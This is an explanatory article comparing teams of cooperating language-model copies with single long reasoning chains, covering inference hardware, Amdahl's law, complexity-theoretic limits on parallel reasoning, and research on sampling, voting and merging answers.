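# Many cooperating copies of a language model compared with one long chain of reasoning

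## Two ways to spend more computation on one problem

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can spend more computation on a hard problem in two ways. One copy of the model can reason for longer before it answers, or many copies can work at once and pool what they find. Long reasoning by a single copy became a standard method in 2024 and 2025, and large teams came later. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a group of about 10,000 communicating agents that had settled a famous question about the motion of fluids by September 2026.

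The two methods can be combined, since each copy in a team also reasons step by step. They differ in whether the extra text extends one long document or is spread across many documents written in parallel.

### Reasoning one token at a time

Language models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again. Each new token depends on all the earlier ones, so the model cannot start on the thousandth until the 999th exists. *All About Transformer Inference*, a chapter of the online textbook How To Scale Your Model, explains that the software stores intermediate results for every past token in a "KV cache". The cache takes up memory, but it saves the model from processing the whole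 text again at each step.

Each pass through the network does a limited amount of computation, so a model that answers at once can do little on a hard question. A model that writes out its steps gets more passes and can use its own partial results. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, called such text a chain of thought, meaning "a series of intermediate reasoning steps". With eight worked examples in its prompt, Google's PaLM 540B set a record on GSM8K, a collection of mathematical word problems.

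Developers then began to train models on chains that the models had written, using reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The model attempts a problem, a program checks the final answer, and training makes the text of successful attempts more probable, so nobody has to write or grade the reasoning.

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1, the model that made this approach famous. On the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest, o1 averaged 74%, against 12% for the company's earlier GPT-4o. Its accuracy rose with more training and with more time spent reasoning. The announcement also reported that o1 scored 83% when the most common answer among 64 samples counted, and 93% when a learned scoring function ranked 1,000 samples.

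Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek published its training method in *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025). For each question, a model called R1-Zero generated 16 attempts. Each attempt earned reward for a correct final answer or code that passed its tests, and also for putting its reasoning in the required format. The training algorithm then subtracted the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divided the result by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 attempts are right and only correctness counts, each right attempt scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The model then shifts toward the text that led to the positive scores. R1-Zero's AIME accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its responses also grew longer, with more checking of earlier steps and more alternative approaches, although it was not rewarded for length.

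The model wrote each of the 16 attempts in isolation, and they were compared only when calculating the update. The procedure did not reward sending useful messages to other copies or making good use of messages received.

### Copies, agents and shared state

A copy is one running instance of a model. All copies have the same weights, the numbers set by training, and differ only in the text they are working from. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a model to work in organisations of up to nine copies. One copy might be a "Data Engineer" and another a "Quantitative Analyst", but the two differ only in their instructions and in what each has done so far. An agent is a copy that can also use tools, such as a search engine or a command line, and act over many steps.

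A copy's context window is the amount of text it can take into account at once. Avalon-M1's copies have a window of 131,072 tokens. Anthropic's Claude 5 models accept a million by default in the coding tool Claude Code, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation. Long jobs overrun even large windows. When an Avalon copy reaches 114,688 tokens, the software replaces its earlier history with a summary of at most 12,000 tokens and keeps only the most recent stretch word for word. A single chain that runs long enough therefore relies partly on a summary of its earlier work. Eight copies with windows of that size can hold about a million tokens between them, though no copy can take all of that text into account at once.

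Shared state is anything that several copies can read and write while they work, such as messages, files, a code repository, or even the stored attention memory. Avalon's copies share a file system and a message board. A copy receives a message at the start of its next turn, never in the middle of a step. Copies form a team if they exchange information while they work, and are independent if they exchange nothing until they finish.

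### Total tokens, longest path and wall-clock time

Three quantities are easy to confuse when comparing these arrangements. Total tokens are all the tokens the copies write, and they largely determine the cost. The longest path is the number of tokens that must be written one after another before the answer is ready. Wall-clock time is how long the user waits.

A model that writes 100 tokens a second needs 10,000 seconds, or about 2.8 hours, to write 1,000,000 tokens in one chain. Ten copies running in parallel can split the same total into 100,000 tokens each and finish in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. But no copy sees what the others found. If one discovers after two minutes that an approach is hopeless, the other nine may go on to rediscover this.

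The results also have to be merged. Models read much faster than they write, because they can process many tokens of existing text at once. Zarov and colleagues assume a reading speed of 15,000 tokens a second in their timing model. At that rate, an eleventh copy with a large enough context window could read all ten transcripts in about 67 seconds, and writing a 5,000-token answer would take another 50 seconds. The whole job would then take just under 19 minutes.

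*Learning Latency-Aware Orchestration for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) formalizes the distinction between waiting time and total computation by representing a job as a graph. Each point is a piece of work, and each arrow is a dependence between two pieces. The waiting time is the largest sum of durations along any path through the graph, while the total computation is the sum over all the points. Saving work outside the slowest path therefore reduces the total computation but not the waiting time.

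Real work divides less neatly than the ten-copy example. Zarov and colleagues compared a team of up to nine agents with a single agent that had to keep going until it had written as much as the team. On 11 of 12 benchmarks, 26 to 50% of the team's tokens lay on the longest path, compared with all of the single agent's. The team's figure would be 11% if nine agents split the writing evenly and never waited. Compared with a single agent that could stop at any point, the team wrote four to eight times as many tokens on those 11 benchmarks but took only 0.7 to 2.6 times as long. On the twelfth, a set of medical questions called HealthBench, the team took three times as long as the single agent, because trials last under three minutes and the fixed time for hiring and planning far exceeded the time for everything else.

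These times are calculated by assuming a writing speed of 50 tokens a second and adding the measured running time of tools. Actual waiting times vary more. *SquidAgent* (Lin, Ye and colleagues, 2026) lists server load, batching, throttling, retries and slow tools among the reasons why a token count predicts elapsed time imperfectly. It also gives a rule for when to split a set of independent subtasks among several agents. One agent's time is the sum of the subtask times. A team's time is that of its slowest worker, plus the time spent on "re-exploration" (workers rediscovering what the planner already knew) and "alignment" (making the separate outputs fit together). Splitting saves time only when one agent would take longer than the team.

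If a team works on four subtasks of 10,000 tokens each in parallel, it can add up to 30,000 tokens of overhead before it takes longer than one chain that works through all 40,000 tokens in sequence. If one subtask takes 31,000 tokens and the other three take 3,000 each, the limit on overhead falls to 9,000, because the team has to wait for the longest subtask.

### Why hardware favours many copies

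To produce a token, a chip must fetch the model's weights from memory, and for a single chain this usually takes longer than the arithmetic. But one fetch can serve many copies, so if 16 copies each need their next token, the chip can fetch the weights once and produce all 16 tokens. Engineers call this batching, and commercial services do it with requests from unrelated users.

The stored histories do not divide up this way, because each copy has its own. How To Scale Your Model uses the example of LLaMA 2-13B, an older open model from Meta whose weights take up 26 GB. A history of 8,192 tokens takes up 6.7 GB, so the histories of four copies take up 26.8 GB, slightly more than the weights. The table gives theoretical best speeds on eight of Google's TPU v5e chips. Its lower rows assume a redesign that cuts the history to a fifth of its size, much as later LLaMA models did.

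| History per copy | Copies at once | Memory for histories (GB) | Tokens a second, each copy | Tokens a second, all copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full size | 1 | 6.7 | 201 | 201 |
| Full size | 8 | 53.6 | 82 | 659 |
| Full size | 16 | 107.2 | 49 | 788 |
| One fifth | 1 | 1.3 | 240 | 240 |
| One fifth | 16 | 21.4 | 138 | 2,212 |
| One fifth | 64 | 85.8 | 59 | 3,757 |

With full-size histories, 16 copies together write only about four times as fast as one, and beyond 16 the chips run out of memory. With the smaller histories, the gain is ninefold. Either way, each copy slows down, so the tenfold speed-up in the earlier example holds only if the operator has spare chips.

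Money buys less speed for a single chain. Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models* calculates that spreading a model over more chips helps until the delays in passing data between them become the main limit. It estimates that speed grows with roughly the cube root of memory bandwidth, so doubling a chain's speed would take about eight times the bandwidth. Speculative decoding, which gets several tokens out of one pass of the large model, can at best double the speed again.

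Long chains also require more computation per token, because in the standard design the model processes the whole history for every new token. Over a million-token chain, that history averages half a million tokens. For a copy that stops at 100,000 tokens, it averages 50,000, so ten such copies generate the same number of tokens with about a tenth as much of this computation. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) gives the example of five unrelated subtasks. An agent that does them in sequence keeps processing the record of the first four while it works on the fifth, where that record is of no use. Newer designs, some of which limit each token to a fixed span of recent history, reduce this extra computation.

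### Four arrangements

*A Survey on Parallel Reasoning* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2025) sorts methods by whether lines of reasoning exchange anything before they finish, and by whether the exchange happens inside one model or between agents. Teams with a manager are also worth separating from teams without one, which makes four arrangements.

Independent copies attempt the same problem, and a vote, a test or another copy then selects an answer. Epoch AI gives xAI's Grok 4 Heavy and OpenAI's o3-pro as examples. A chain that commits early to a bad approach often fails to recover, a weakness that Wang and colleagues call the "prefix trap", but another copy may start with a better approach. The user waits for the slowest attempt and then for the selection.

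In branching, one model's reasoning splits into threads that later rejoin. Each thread starts with the text the model wrote before the split, and in some designs the threads can also use one another's unfinished text. An early version, Skeleton-of-Thought, has the model write a short outline and then expand its points in parallel.

An orchestrator divides a task, hands the parts to subagents and merges their results. Anthropic's Claude Research works this way. Its subagents look into different parts of a question and change nothing that the others depend on. The longest sequence of dependent steps consists of the planning, the slowest subagent's work and the merging.

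Peers with shared state read and write the same messages or files while they work. This lets them build on each other's discoveries before the work is finished, but they can also interfere with each other. Epoch AI gives the example of Claude Code, where several instances may edit one repository and make conflicting changes. Many systems are hybrids, such as Avalon-M1, in which one copy acts as chief executive and hires the others, but any copy can message any other or read its full record of work.

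### The two questions

Many comparisons between a team and a single chain are hard to interpret because their budgets differ. Claude Research outperformed a single agent by 90.2% on Anthropic's internal research test, but it used 3.75 times as many tokens, and a single agent might also have done better with that many. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) finds that larger token budgets favour more parallel sessions over one long one. A team can outperform a single copy by reaching the same answer sooner or by finding an answer that the single copy never would. The newsletter Understanding AI judged in autumn 2026 that it was still an open question whether teams add capability or only speed.

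The other, more central question is whether reasoning skills learned alone carry over to teamwork. They plausibly should, because a model that has learned to break up a problem and catch its own mistakes can apply the same skills to another copy's draft. But a lone reasoner never has to decide what to report, when to wait for another copy's result or how far to trust it, so training like R1-Zero's gives it no practice at these decisions. Noam Brown, who works on multi-agent systems at OpenAI, has said that earlier reasoning models seemed to prefer working alone. If that habit comes from the training, more solitary reinforcement learning may not change it, and developers will have to train copies together.

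## Reasoning that has to be done in order

How much a team can gain over a single chain depends especially on which steps of the problem need the results of earlier ones. Suppose a ring lies in one of a thousand closed boxes. One person who opens a box a minute may need 1,000 minutes to find it, while a thousand people need one minute. Now suppose that a book in a library of ten million gives the ring's location, and that a trail of 1,000 references leads to it, each naming the next book. At one reference a minute, following the trail takes 1,000 minutes whether there is one reader or a thousand, because nobody knows where to look next until somebody has read the previous reference. If the thousand readers ignored the trail and divided up the library, each checking one book a minute, they could need 10,000 minutes.

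*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) makes the same contrast with Sudoku. A solver can fill in many blanks of an easy puzzle independently, but in a hard puzzle each blank depends on others. A stack of easy puzzles may take as much work as one hard puzzle, but extra solvers speed up only the stack.

### Amdahl's law

Most jobs mix the two kinds of work. The computer architect Gene Amdahl argued in 1967 that the serial part limits the gain from extra processors, however many there are. The usual formula is

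speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

where s is the share of the work that must be serial and N is the number of workers. If one worker needs an hour for the whole job, the serial part takes s hours whatever happens, and N workers divide the other 1 − s hours among themselves.

If a tenth of a one-hour job must be done in order (s = 0.1) and 100 workers split the rest (N = 100), the job takes 0.1 + 0.009 = 0.109 hours, a speed-up of about 9.2. With ten workers the speed-up is 5.3, and with a thousand it is 9.9. It cannot exceed 1/s, or 10, however many workers are added.

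The formula leaves out the work of dividing the task and merging the results, so real teams do worse. The longest path sets a similar limit. On most of Avalon-M1's benchmarks, 26 to 50% of the team's tokens are on that path. At those percentages, a team could write its text only about two to four times as fast as one copy writing all of it, even if tools, reading and waiting took no time.

The serial share can shrink as a job grows. Suppose a search takes 10 hours of planning and 90 hours of checking candidates, and only the checking can be divided. With ten times as many candidates and the same planning, s falls from 10% to about 1.1%, and 100 workers give a speed-up of about 48. Large teams therefore suit large searches better than the first example suggests.

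### Problems that may have no parallel shortcut

Amdahl's law takes the serial share as given. A cleverer method might remove some of it, and complexity theorists study when that is possible.

Liu and colleagues use a standard definition of parallel problems based on circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. A circuit's width is the number of gates that can work at once, and its depth is the number of layers a signal must pass through. A problem is parallel if circuits can solve it with a width that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length n, and a depth that grows no faster than a fixed power of log n. For an input of a million symbols, log n is about 20 (in base 2), so a depth of (log n)² would be about 400 layers. The class of parallel problems is called TC, for threshold circuits, and they call problems outside it "inherently serial".

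The hypothesis in the paper's title is that progress on many important problems, including reasoning and decision making, requires more serial computation, not just more parallel computation. It rests on the widely held but unproved assumption that TC is strictly smaller than P, the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

If the assumption is right, the hardest problems in P, known as P-complete, have no efficient parallel method, because such a method for any one of them would yield one for every problem in P. The standard example is working out the output of a given circuit from its inputs. Another is predicting certain cellular automata, which are rows of cells that update in steps according to their neighbours. The automaton called Rule 110 has only eight rules, but in general the way to find a distant row is to compute all the rows before it.

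The case that mathematics questions need serial reasoning is weaker. Liu and colleagues point out that the solution to a school word problem forms a graph of arithmetic operations, some of which need the results of others. This resembles a P-complete problem about arithmetic circuits, but that does not prove that the questions people ask are serial in the same sense, and many of them take only a few steps.

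The definition also explains why writing out reasoning helps. A transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, has a fixed number of layers. Under standard assumptions about numerical precision, one pass through it can solve only problems in TC⁰, the part of TC in which depth stays constant regardless of input length. A chain of thought escapes this limit because each new token feeds into the next pass. However, Liu and colleagues prove that a diffusion model, which refines a draft over many passes, stays within TC⁰ under certain conditions even with unlimited passes.

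### One long chain against many short ones

Short chains can fail on much simpler problems too. *Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) studies a task in which the model receives a randomly ordered list of links between numbered points. The points form two separate networks of the same shape. The model has to say which of two end points is in the same network as a given starting point, so a guess is right half the time.

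Their first theorem compares one long chain with a majority vote among very short ones. A single chain can always solve the task if its length grows moderately with the size of the network. A vote among chains of fixed length does hardly better than guessing on some networks, unless the number of chains grows faster than any polynomial in the network's size.

There is a constant c such that a transformer can solve every case on a network of n points with a chain of at most n^c tokens. For any constants a and b, a majority vote among n^a chains of at most b tokens each has a worst-case accuracy of at most 1/2 + o(1), where o(1) shrinks to zero as n grows. The second result assumes that TC⁰ does not contain all of L, the class of problems that a computer can solve with working memory proportional to log n.

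The long chain succeeds because it can write out a systematic search, first of all the points one link away, then of those two links away, and so on. A chain of fixed length is a fixed number of passes through the model, so a constant-depth circuit can simulate it, and counting the votes of many such chains takes one more gate. If the vote solved the task, a TC⁰ circuit could solve it too, which would imply that TC⁰ contains all of L.

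This theorem covers only chains of constant length, but real chains run to thousands of tokens. For longer chains, Mirtaheri and colleagues replaced the transformer with a simplified search procedure that looks up the neighbours of one point per query. They assumed that a chain of thought can do no more than this procedure can with a number of queries proportional to the chain's length. If each network is a single path of L points, L − 1 queries always suffice, but a procedure limited to (L − 2)/2 or fewer is right exactly half the time. With 100 points, 99 queries guarantee the right answer, while 49 do no better than guessing.

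The exponential gap in the paper's subtitle comes from a network with a string of d junctions. Two routes lead from each junction to the next, one with l links and the other with 2l, and the searcher cannot tell them apart without following them. It can query only points that it has already found. Guessing costs 1.5l queries per junction on average, and over many junctions the total is very unlikely to fall far below 1.5ld. For any δ between 0 and 1:

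- Some searcher with (1 + δ) × 2ld queries succeeds with probability at least 1 − exp(−dδ²/2).
- Every searcher with at most (1 − δ) × 1.5ld queries succeeds with probability at most 1/2 + exp(−3dδ²/4).

With 400 junctions, routes of 10 and 20 links, and δ = 0.2, a chain with 9,600 queries succeeds more than 99.9% of the time. A chain with half as many queries has at most a 50.0006% chance of succeeding, and more than a billion such chains would have to vote for the result to be right two-thirds of the time.

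Mirtaheri and colleagues then trained small transformers on similar networks with dead ends added. Some learned from examples of shortest paths, and others from records of searches that took wrong turns and backtracked. With five junctions, the models trained on searches always found a valid route, while those trained on shortest paths never did when they chose the most probable token at each step. Across different numbers of junctions, the shortest-path models did about as well as random guessing at every turn, which succeeds with probability 1/(3 × 4^(d−1)) for d junctions, or 1 in 768 for five. With random guessing, it would take about 530 independent copies to have an even chance that at least one finds the route through five junctions, and about 545,000 for ten.

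Three reasoning models with about 32 billion parameters each, including Qwen3-32B, showed a similar pattern on a small network. They needed roughly a thousand tokens to do better than chance, partly because they began by describing their approach. Voting helped only once chains were longer than that. The paper is less clear about whether to use further tokens on longer chains or more copies. In the small-model experiments, longer chains were always a better use of a fixed token budget than more chains, but the paper concludes in its discussion that adding copies works better once chains are long enough.

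Reinforcement learning also lengthened the chains. Mirtaheri and colleagues took a model trained on direct routes, had it attempt 500,000 problems, and trained it further on the attempts that found a valid route. After four rounds, its accuracy on networks with three junctions had risen from 21% to 92%. Some successful attempts included backtracking, which was absent from the original training data, and the model learned to backtrack more often. DeepSeek's R1-Zero showed similar growth in length on a much larger scale.

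### What communication makes possible

In all these comparisons the short chains work independently. Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2026), in *Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, worked out what changes when copies can exchange messages. In their model, w agents each receive an equal share of n input items, and one agent, the manager, gives the answer. An agent can write a token for itself, send a token to one or all of the others, or receive one. They count the total work, the length of the longest path and the number of messages.

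Two results hold for every task. First, one agent can imitate any team by playing each member in turn, with the same total work up to a constant factor, so a team can save time but not much computation. Second, any substantial speed-up requires communication. If a team needs only a bounded number of messages to solve a task, however long the input and however many agents there are, then one agent could solve it in a bounded number of steps.

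The time a team saves depends on the task. In the table, O(x) means that some method needs at most a constant times x, and Θ(x) means that no method can improve on that by more than a constant factor.

| Task | Total work | Longest path | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall: look up one item | Θ(w) | Θ(1) | Θ(1) |
| State tracking: apply n operations in order | Θ(n) | O(n/w + log w) | Θ(w) |
| Multi-hop reasoning: follow k links between facts | O(wk) | O(k) | Θ(k), if w > 1 |

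For recall, each agent checks its own share of the input, and the one that finds the item reports it. A single transformer can also find an item in about one step, so the team is no faster, but it can search an input too long for one context window.

State tracking means working out the final state after a series of steps, such as chess moves or program instructions. Agents can divide up the simplest version, parity, even though state tracking looks serial. Parity means deciding whether a string of bits contains an even or odd number of ones. Suppose four agents share the string 11100100, two bits each. They find even, odd, odd and even. The first agent sends its result to the second, and the third sends its result to the fourth. The second and fourth agents each combine the result they receive with their own, and both get odd. The second then sends its new result to the fourth, which combines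 the two and answers "even".

The team can divide the list because an agent can reduce a middle section to one short result without knowing what came before it. With a million bits and 1,000 agents, each agent handles 1,000 bits, and ten rounds of merging follow. The longest path is therefore on the order of a thousand steps, compared with a million for a single chain. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues prove that for parity and many similar tasks, the longest path must be at least proportional to n/w, the number of bits divided by the number of agents, so only the merging term could be improved.

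Multi-hop reasoning resembles the trail of references. To answer "Who is the friend of Ben's boss?", the agent that holds the fact about Ben's boss must send the name before another agent can look up the friend. The second agent cannot prepare one short answer in advance because it does not yet have the name. A question with k links takes about k rounds, and in the worst case no method improves on this by more than a factor of log(n + k). A single agent with all the facts would also need about k steps, so the team saves no time and has to send messages as well.

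Rizvi-Martel and colleagues tested the three methods on two of Meta's Llama models, mainly one with 70 billion parameters. To test recall, they hid a fact at various positions in documents of 10,000 to 100,000 words. When independent copies each read the whole document and then voted, they scored 10% or less in 6 of the 121 combinations of length and position, including three at the greatest length. The lowest score for a team that divided up the document was 70%.

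On parity, the merging method was more accurate than voting, especially on longer strings. As predicted, the longest path shrank as messages increased, but it eventually grew again because the models repeated the question and explained the procedure. On multi-hop questions, the team generally did better than voting, by a wider margin with 500 facts than with 100. Voting sometimes did better on questions with only four links, perhaps because the team could fail at each round.

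These tests show that communication can help, but the researchers decided in advance what each model would send and to which others, so the models did not have to discover the method or decide what to report. The main comparison was also with voting, so the results do not show how the teams would have compared with one long chain.

### How far the theory reaches

Some of these results depend on conjectures. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that one of their AI models had disproved another conjecture, the exponential time hypothesis, as The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* reported. Hundreds of studies rely on that hypothesis, although Ryan Williams of MIT, a leading researcher in the field, had long doubted it. The assumptions about TC and L may be sounder, but they are still unproven, though widely accepted. The results about the simplified searcher need no such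 conjecture, but Mirtaheri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has proved that transformers are limited in the same way. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues also idealise the transformer by assuming that each attention head looks at exactly one earlier position.

The theorems also describe worst cases or networks designed to be difficult. Liu and colleagues note that a parallel method may solve most cases that arise in practice, or give a good enough approximate answer. Copies can also try to solve a serial problem by guessing. The number of guesses needed grows exponentially with the number of steps, but the rate depends on how good the guesses are. A model that chooses correctly with probability 0.25 at each of ten steps succeeds in about one attempt in a million, while one that chooses correctly with probability 0.9 succeeds in about one in three. The two routes in the junction networks are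 designed to look alike, but an experienced mathematician or a well-trained model often has some idea which approach is promising.

The theorems also do not imply that longer chains are always better. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) compares a model's different attempts at the same question. On mathematics benchmarks, choosing the shortest attempt raised average accuracy by 2.2 to 15.7 percentage points over choosing one at random. Across all the benchmarks, choosing the longest lowered it by 5.4 to 18.8 points. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) finds that on several problems from the 2024 AIME, R1's accuracy rose with the length of its reasoning up to a point and then fell. The theory sets a minimum length for certain problems, but an attempt that runs far past the minimum may be long because the model is not making progress.

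The largest gaps between long and short chains apply to copies that do not communicate. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues prove that if each copy's chain is limited to about log n tokens, the number of copies needed to compute the parity of n bits by majority vote grows exponentially with some power of n. If the copies can exchange messages, n of them can compute parity exactly with a longest path of about log n. The network task that Mirtaheri and colleagues studied is not inherently serial either. It is in L, and every problem in L is also in TC, so circuits of modest depth can solve it if their gates pass results to one another. Such circuits allow many more connections than copies that receive one token at a time, so a practical team might not be as fast.

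Repeated communication also lets a team reason in sequence. Suppose 100 copies each write 1,000 tokens, exchange short summaries, and do this 50 times. The longest path is at least 50,000 tokens, and the work in the last round can build on results from all the earlier ones. If the copies had stopped after the first round without communicating, each could have built only on its own 1,000 tokens. In the extreme case, the copies take turns and can follow a trail of references as a single chain would, although they save no time. This works only if each message contains everything the next copy needs, which is one bit for parity but may be many pages for a half-finished proof.

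## Independent copies and the merging of their answers

The simplest way to use many copies is to have each work alone and merge their answers at the end. Nobody has to design a way for the copies to communicate, and one copy's mistake cannot spread to another. The method works only if at least one copy finds the right answer and the merging step selects it, which is often the harder part.

### The chance that one of N copies succeeds

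Suppose a copy solves a certain problem with probability p, and so fails with probability 1 − p. If N copies work independently, the probability that they all fail is (1 − p) multiplied by itself N times. The probability that at least one succeeds is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^N

If each copy succeeds with probability p = 0.1, all of N = 16 independent copies fail with probability 0.9^16, or about 0.19, so at least one succeeds with probability 0.81. Best-of-N, which returns the best result among N independent copies, has the same success rate if its verifier always recognises a right answer. With 44 copies the rate reaches 0.99. If p is only 0.01, the rate is 0.15 with 16 copies and reaches 0.80 with about 160.

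*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) calls this method repeated sampling and tests it on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues with automatic tests. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the issues with one attempt at each and 56% with 250, while the best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%. Five attempts by the DeepSeek model solved slightly more issues than one attempt by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at about a fifth of the cost.

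### Why copies fail together

The formula holds for one problem with a fixed p, but it overestimates the share solved when p is an average over problems of varying difficulty. Suppose p is 0.2 on half of the problems and zero on the rest. The average is still 0.1, but 16 copies solve only 0.5 × (1 − 0.8^16), or 49%, of the problems instead of the 81% the formula gives. All the copies have the same weights, so a problem that is impossible for one copy is impossible for all of them. In this example, if 15 copies have already failed, the problem is probably one of the impossible ones, and the sixteenth copy has a 0.7% chance of success instead of 10%.

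Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, prove that the formula with an average p gives only an upper limit whenever problems vary in difficulty. They also analysed 256 attempts by a small Llama model at each of 500 mathematics problems. A single attempt was right about 27% of the time. At least one of the 256 attempts was right on 88% of the problems, whereas the formula predicts practically all of them. The model's success rate on a given problem hardly changed from one session to the next, so the copies' errors were correlated because the same problems were hard for all of them, not because their random choices were linked.

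The hardest problems also slow the fall in the average failure rate. On a single problem, each extra copy cuts the failure rate by the same factor. But if the values of p are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average failure rate after N attempts is 1/(N + 1), so halving it requires roughly doubling the number of copies. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found that failure fell exponentially on each of 128 mathematics problems, but the average fell much more slowly because a few problems with a tiny p remained unsolved.

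Using different models does not necessarily help. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Yet for 98.4% of the questions, at least one model chose the right answer.

Another idea is to give each copy a different strategy. Nitarach's *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) tested this with eight copies of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b in a contest of 50 olympiad-level mathematics problems. With identical instructions, the copies solved 39.3 problems on average over 21 runs. Mixtures of strategies such as "work backwards" scored 38 to 40, well within the normal variation between runs. The random choices in ordinary sampling already gave some variety, and the alternative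 strategies tended to make each copy less accurate. *OPE* (2026) reports better results from training. It gives each copy a different outline and uses reinforcement learning to improve the reasoning that follows. The gains were largest on the hardest problems.

### When the verifier makes mistakes

Few tasks have a perfect verifier. Suppose a verifier accepts every right answer but also 5% of wrong ones. With p = 0.1, it will accept about 100 right and 45 wrong answers out of 1,000, so an accepted answer is right 69% of the time. If the system returns the first accepted answer, 16 copies succeed 63% of the time instead of the 81% they would reach with a perfect verifier, and adding more copies cannot raise that above 69%. With p = 0.01, the limit falls to 17%. A small error rate therefore does the most harm on hard problems, which are the ones that need many copies.

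In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) found this problem in two coding benchmarks with incomplete tests. Weaker models produced more wrong programs that passed the tests, so no amount of resampling would let them match one attempt by a sufficiently strong model. If a wrong program did harm, the best number of attempts was often below ten.

Tests can also reject correct solutions. Brown and colleagues checked 122 programming-contest problems and found that the tests for 35 of them rejected solutions the dataset listed as correct.

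### Voting without a verifier

For questions with short answers, a vote can replace the verifier. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) introduced sampling several chains of thought and returning the most common final answer. The idea is that many lines of reasoning lead to the right answer, while mistaken ones tend to reach different answers. Voting improved the results of all four models in the study, and later those of o1.

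The right answer wins the vote if it gets more votes than any other answer, even without a majority. If a model is right 30% of the time and spreads its mistakes over dozens of different answers, a vote among many copies will almost always be right. But if one wrong answer comes up 40% of the time, a vote among 100 copies is right only about 11% of the time, and a vote among 1,000 almost never, even though a single copy is still right 30% of the time. Adding voters makes it more certain that the model's most common answer wins, whether or not that answer is right.

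This explains why voting stops improving so early. In Bay and Yearick's data, the vote levelled off at 45% after about 64 samples. The right answer had an outright majority on only 20% of the problems, so more than half of the vote's successes came from problems where the model was usually wrong but its mistakes were scattered. Brown and colleagues found a wider gap between generating a right answer and choosing it when they tested Llama-3-8B on 128 mathematics problems. Going from 100 to 10,000 samples raised the share of problems with at least one right answer from 82.9% to 98.4%. Their methods for choosing an answer included voting and a learned scoring model, and the best of them improved only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

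Voting can also do harm. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) tested two small models on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 hard multiple-choice science questions. Voting backfired on 57% of the questions for one model and 66% for the other, whose accuracy was already close to chance. Agreement among the copies was a poor guide to whether they were right.

More voters may also mean less time for each. In Nitarach's contest, everything had to run on one chip within five hours. When a smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, went from 8 copies to 32, each copy had less time to reason and its accuracy fell from 61% to 52%. The vote solved 26 problems instead of 31. The larger model's best vote solved 42 problems, but a set of 20 samples from it contained right answers to about 45.5 problems on average, so better selection could have solved a few more.

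One way to recover these losses is to add a check on the winning answer. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) distinguishes "rescues", in which the check replaces a wrong answer with a right one, from "regressions", in which it does the opposite. A check by a second model could improve a weaker model's answers, but the study did not establish that this was better than using the more accurate model alone.

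### Training a model to merge solutions

Voting uses only the final answers. A copy that reads the full solutions can look for mistakes, choose a well-argued minority answer, or combine correct steps from several failed attempts. In *The Majority is not always right*, Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, to do this. The model received a problem and eight attempted solutions, and earned a reward if its own final answer was right. The table shows accuracy on two mathematics contests, the AIME and the Harvard-MIT tournament (HMMT).

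| How eight solutions become one answer | AIME 2025 (%) | HMMT 2025 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No merging, one solution only | 35.7 | 22.8 |
| Highest score from a 72-billion-parameter scoring model | 40.4 | 22.0 |
| Majority vote | 45.9 | 26.7 |
| Merging by the untrained model | 44.9 | 27.9 |
| Merging by the trained model | 50.0 | 32.1 |
| Perfect selection | 61.4 | 44.3 |

Without training, the model merged the copies' answers about as well as a vote did. Training added four to five points, mostly on problems where the copies disagreed widely. Zhao and colleagues trained the model on all the sets of solutions in which the most common answer was wrong, and on half as many in which it was right. Training only on the sets where it was wrong, or on every available set, brought much smaller gains.

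Untrained merging does better in some settings. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods using similar amounts of computation, with Llama 3.1 70B and 1,000 general-knowledge and reasoning questions. One chain scored 64.3%. Voting reached 68.7% with ten samples and then levelled off. Debate between agents reached 70.0%, and mixture-of-agents reached 71.4%. In mixture-of-agents, several copies answer independently, and each copy in the next layer reads all their answers and writes a new one. With 1,000 questions, each score has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so the order of the top methods is uncertain. Extra computation had a clearer benefit, adding about two points on easy questions and nine on hard ones.

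### Merging over several rounds

*PaCoRe* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) repeats the merging so that later copies can build on earlier results. In the first round, several copies reason about the problem independently. The software keeps each copy's final conclusion and discards its reasoning. Every copy in the next round then reasons from the problem and all of these conclusions. In the last round, a single copy reads the latest conclusions and gives the answer.

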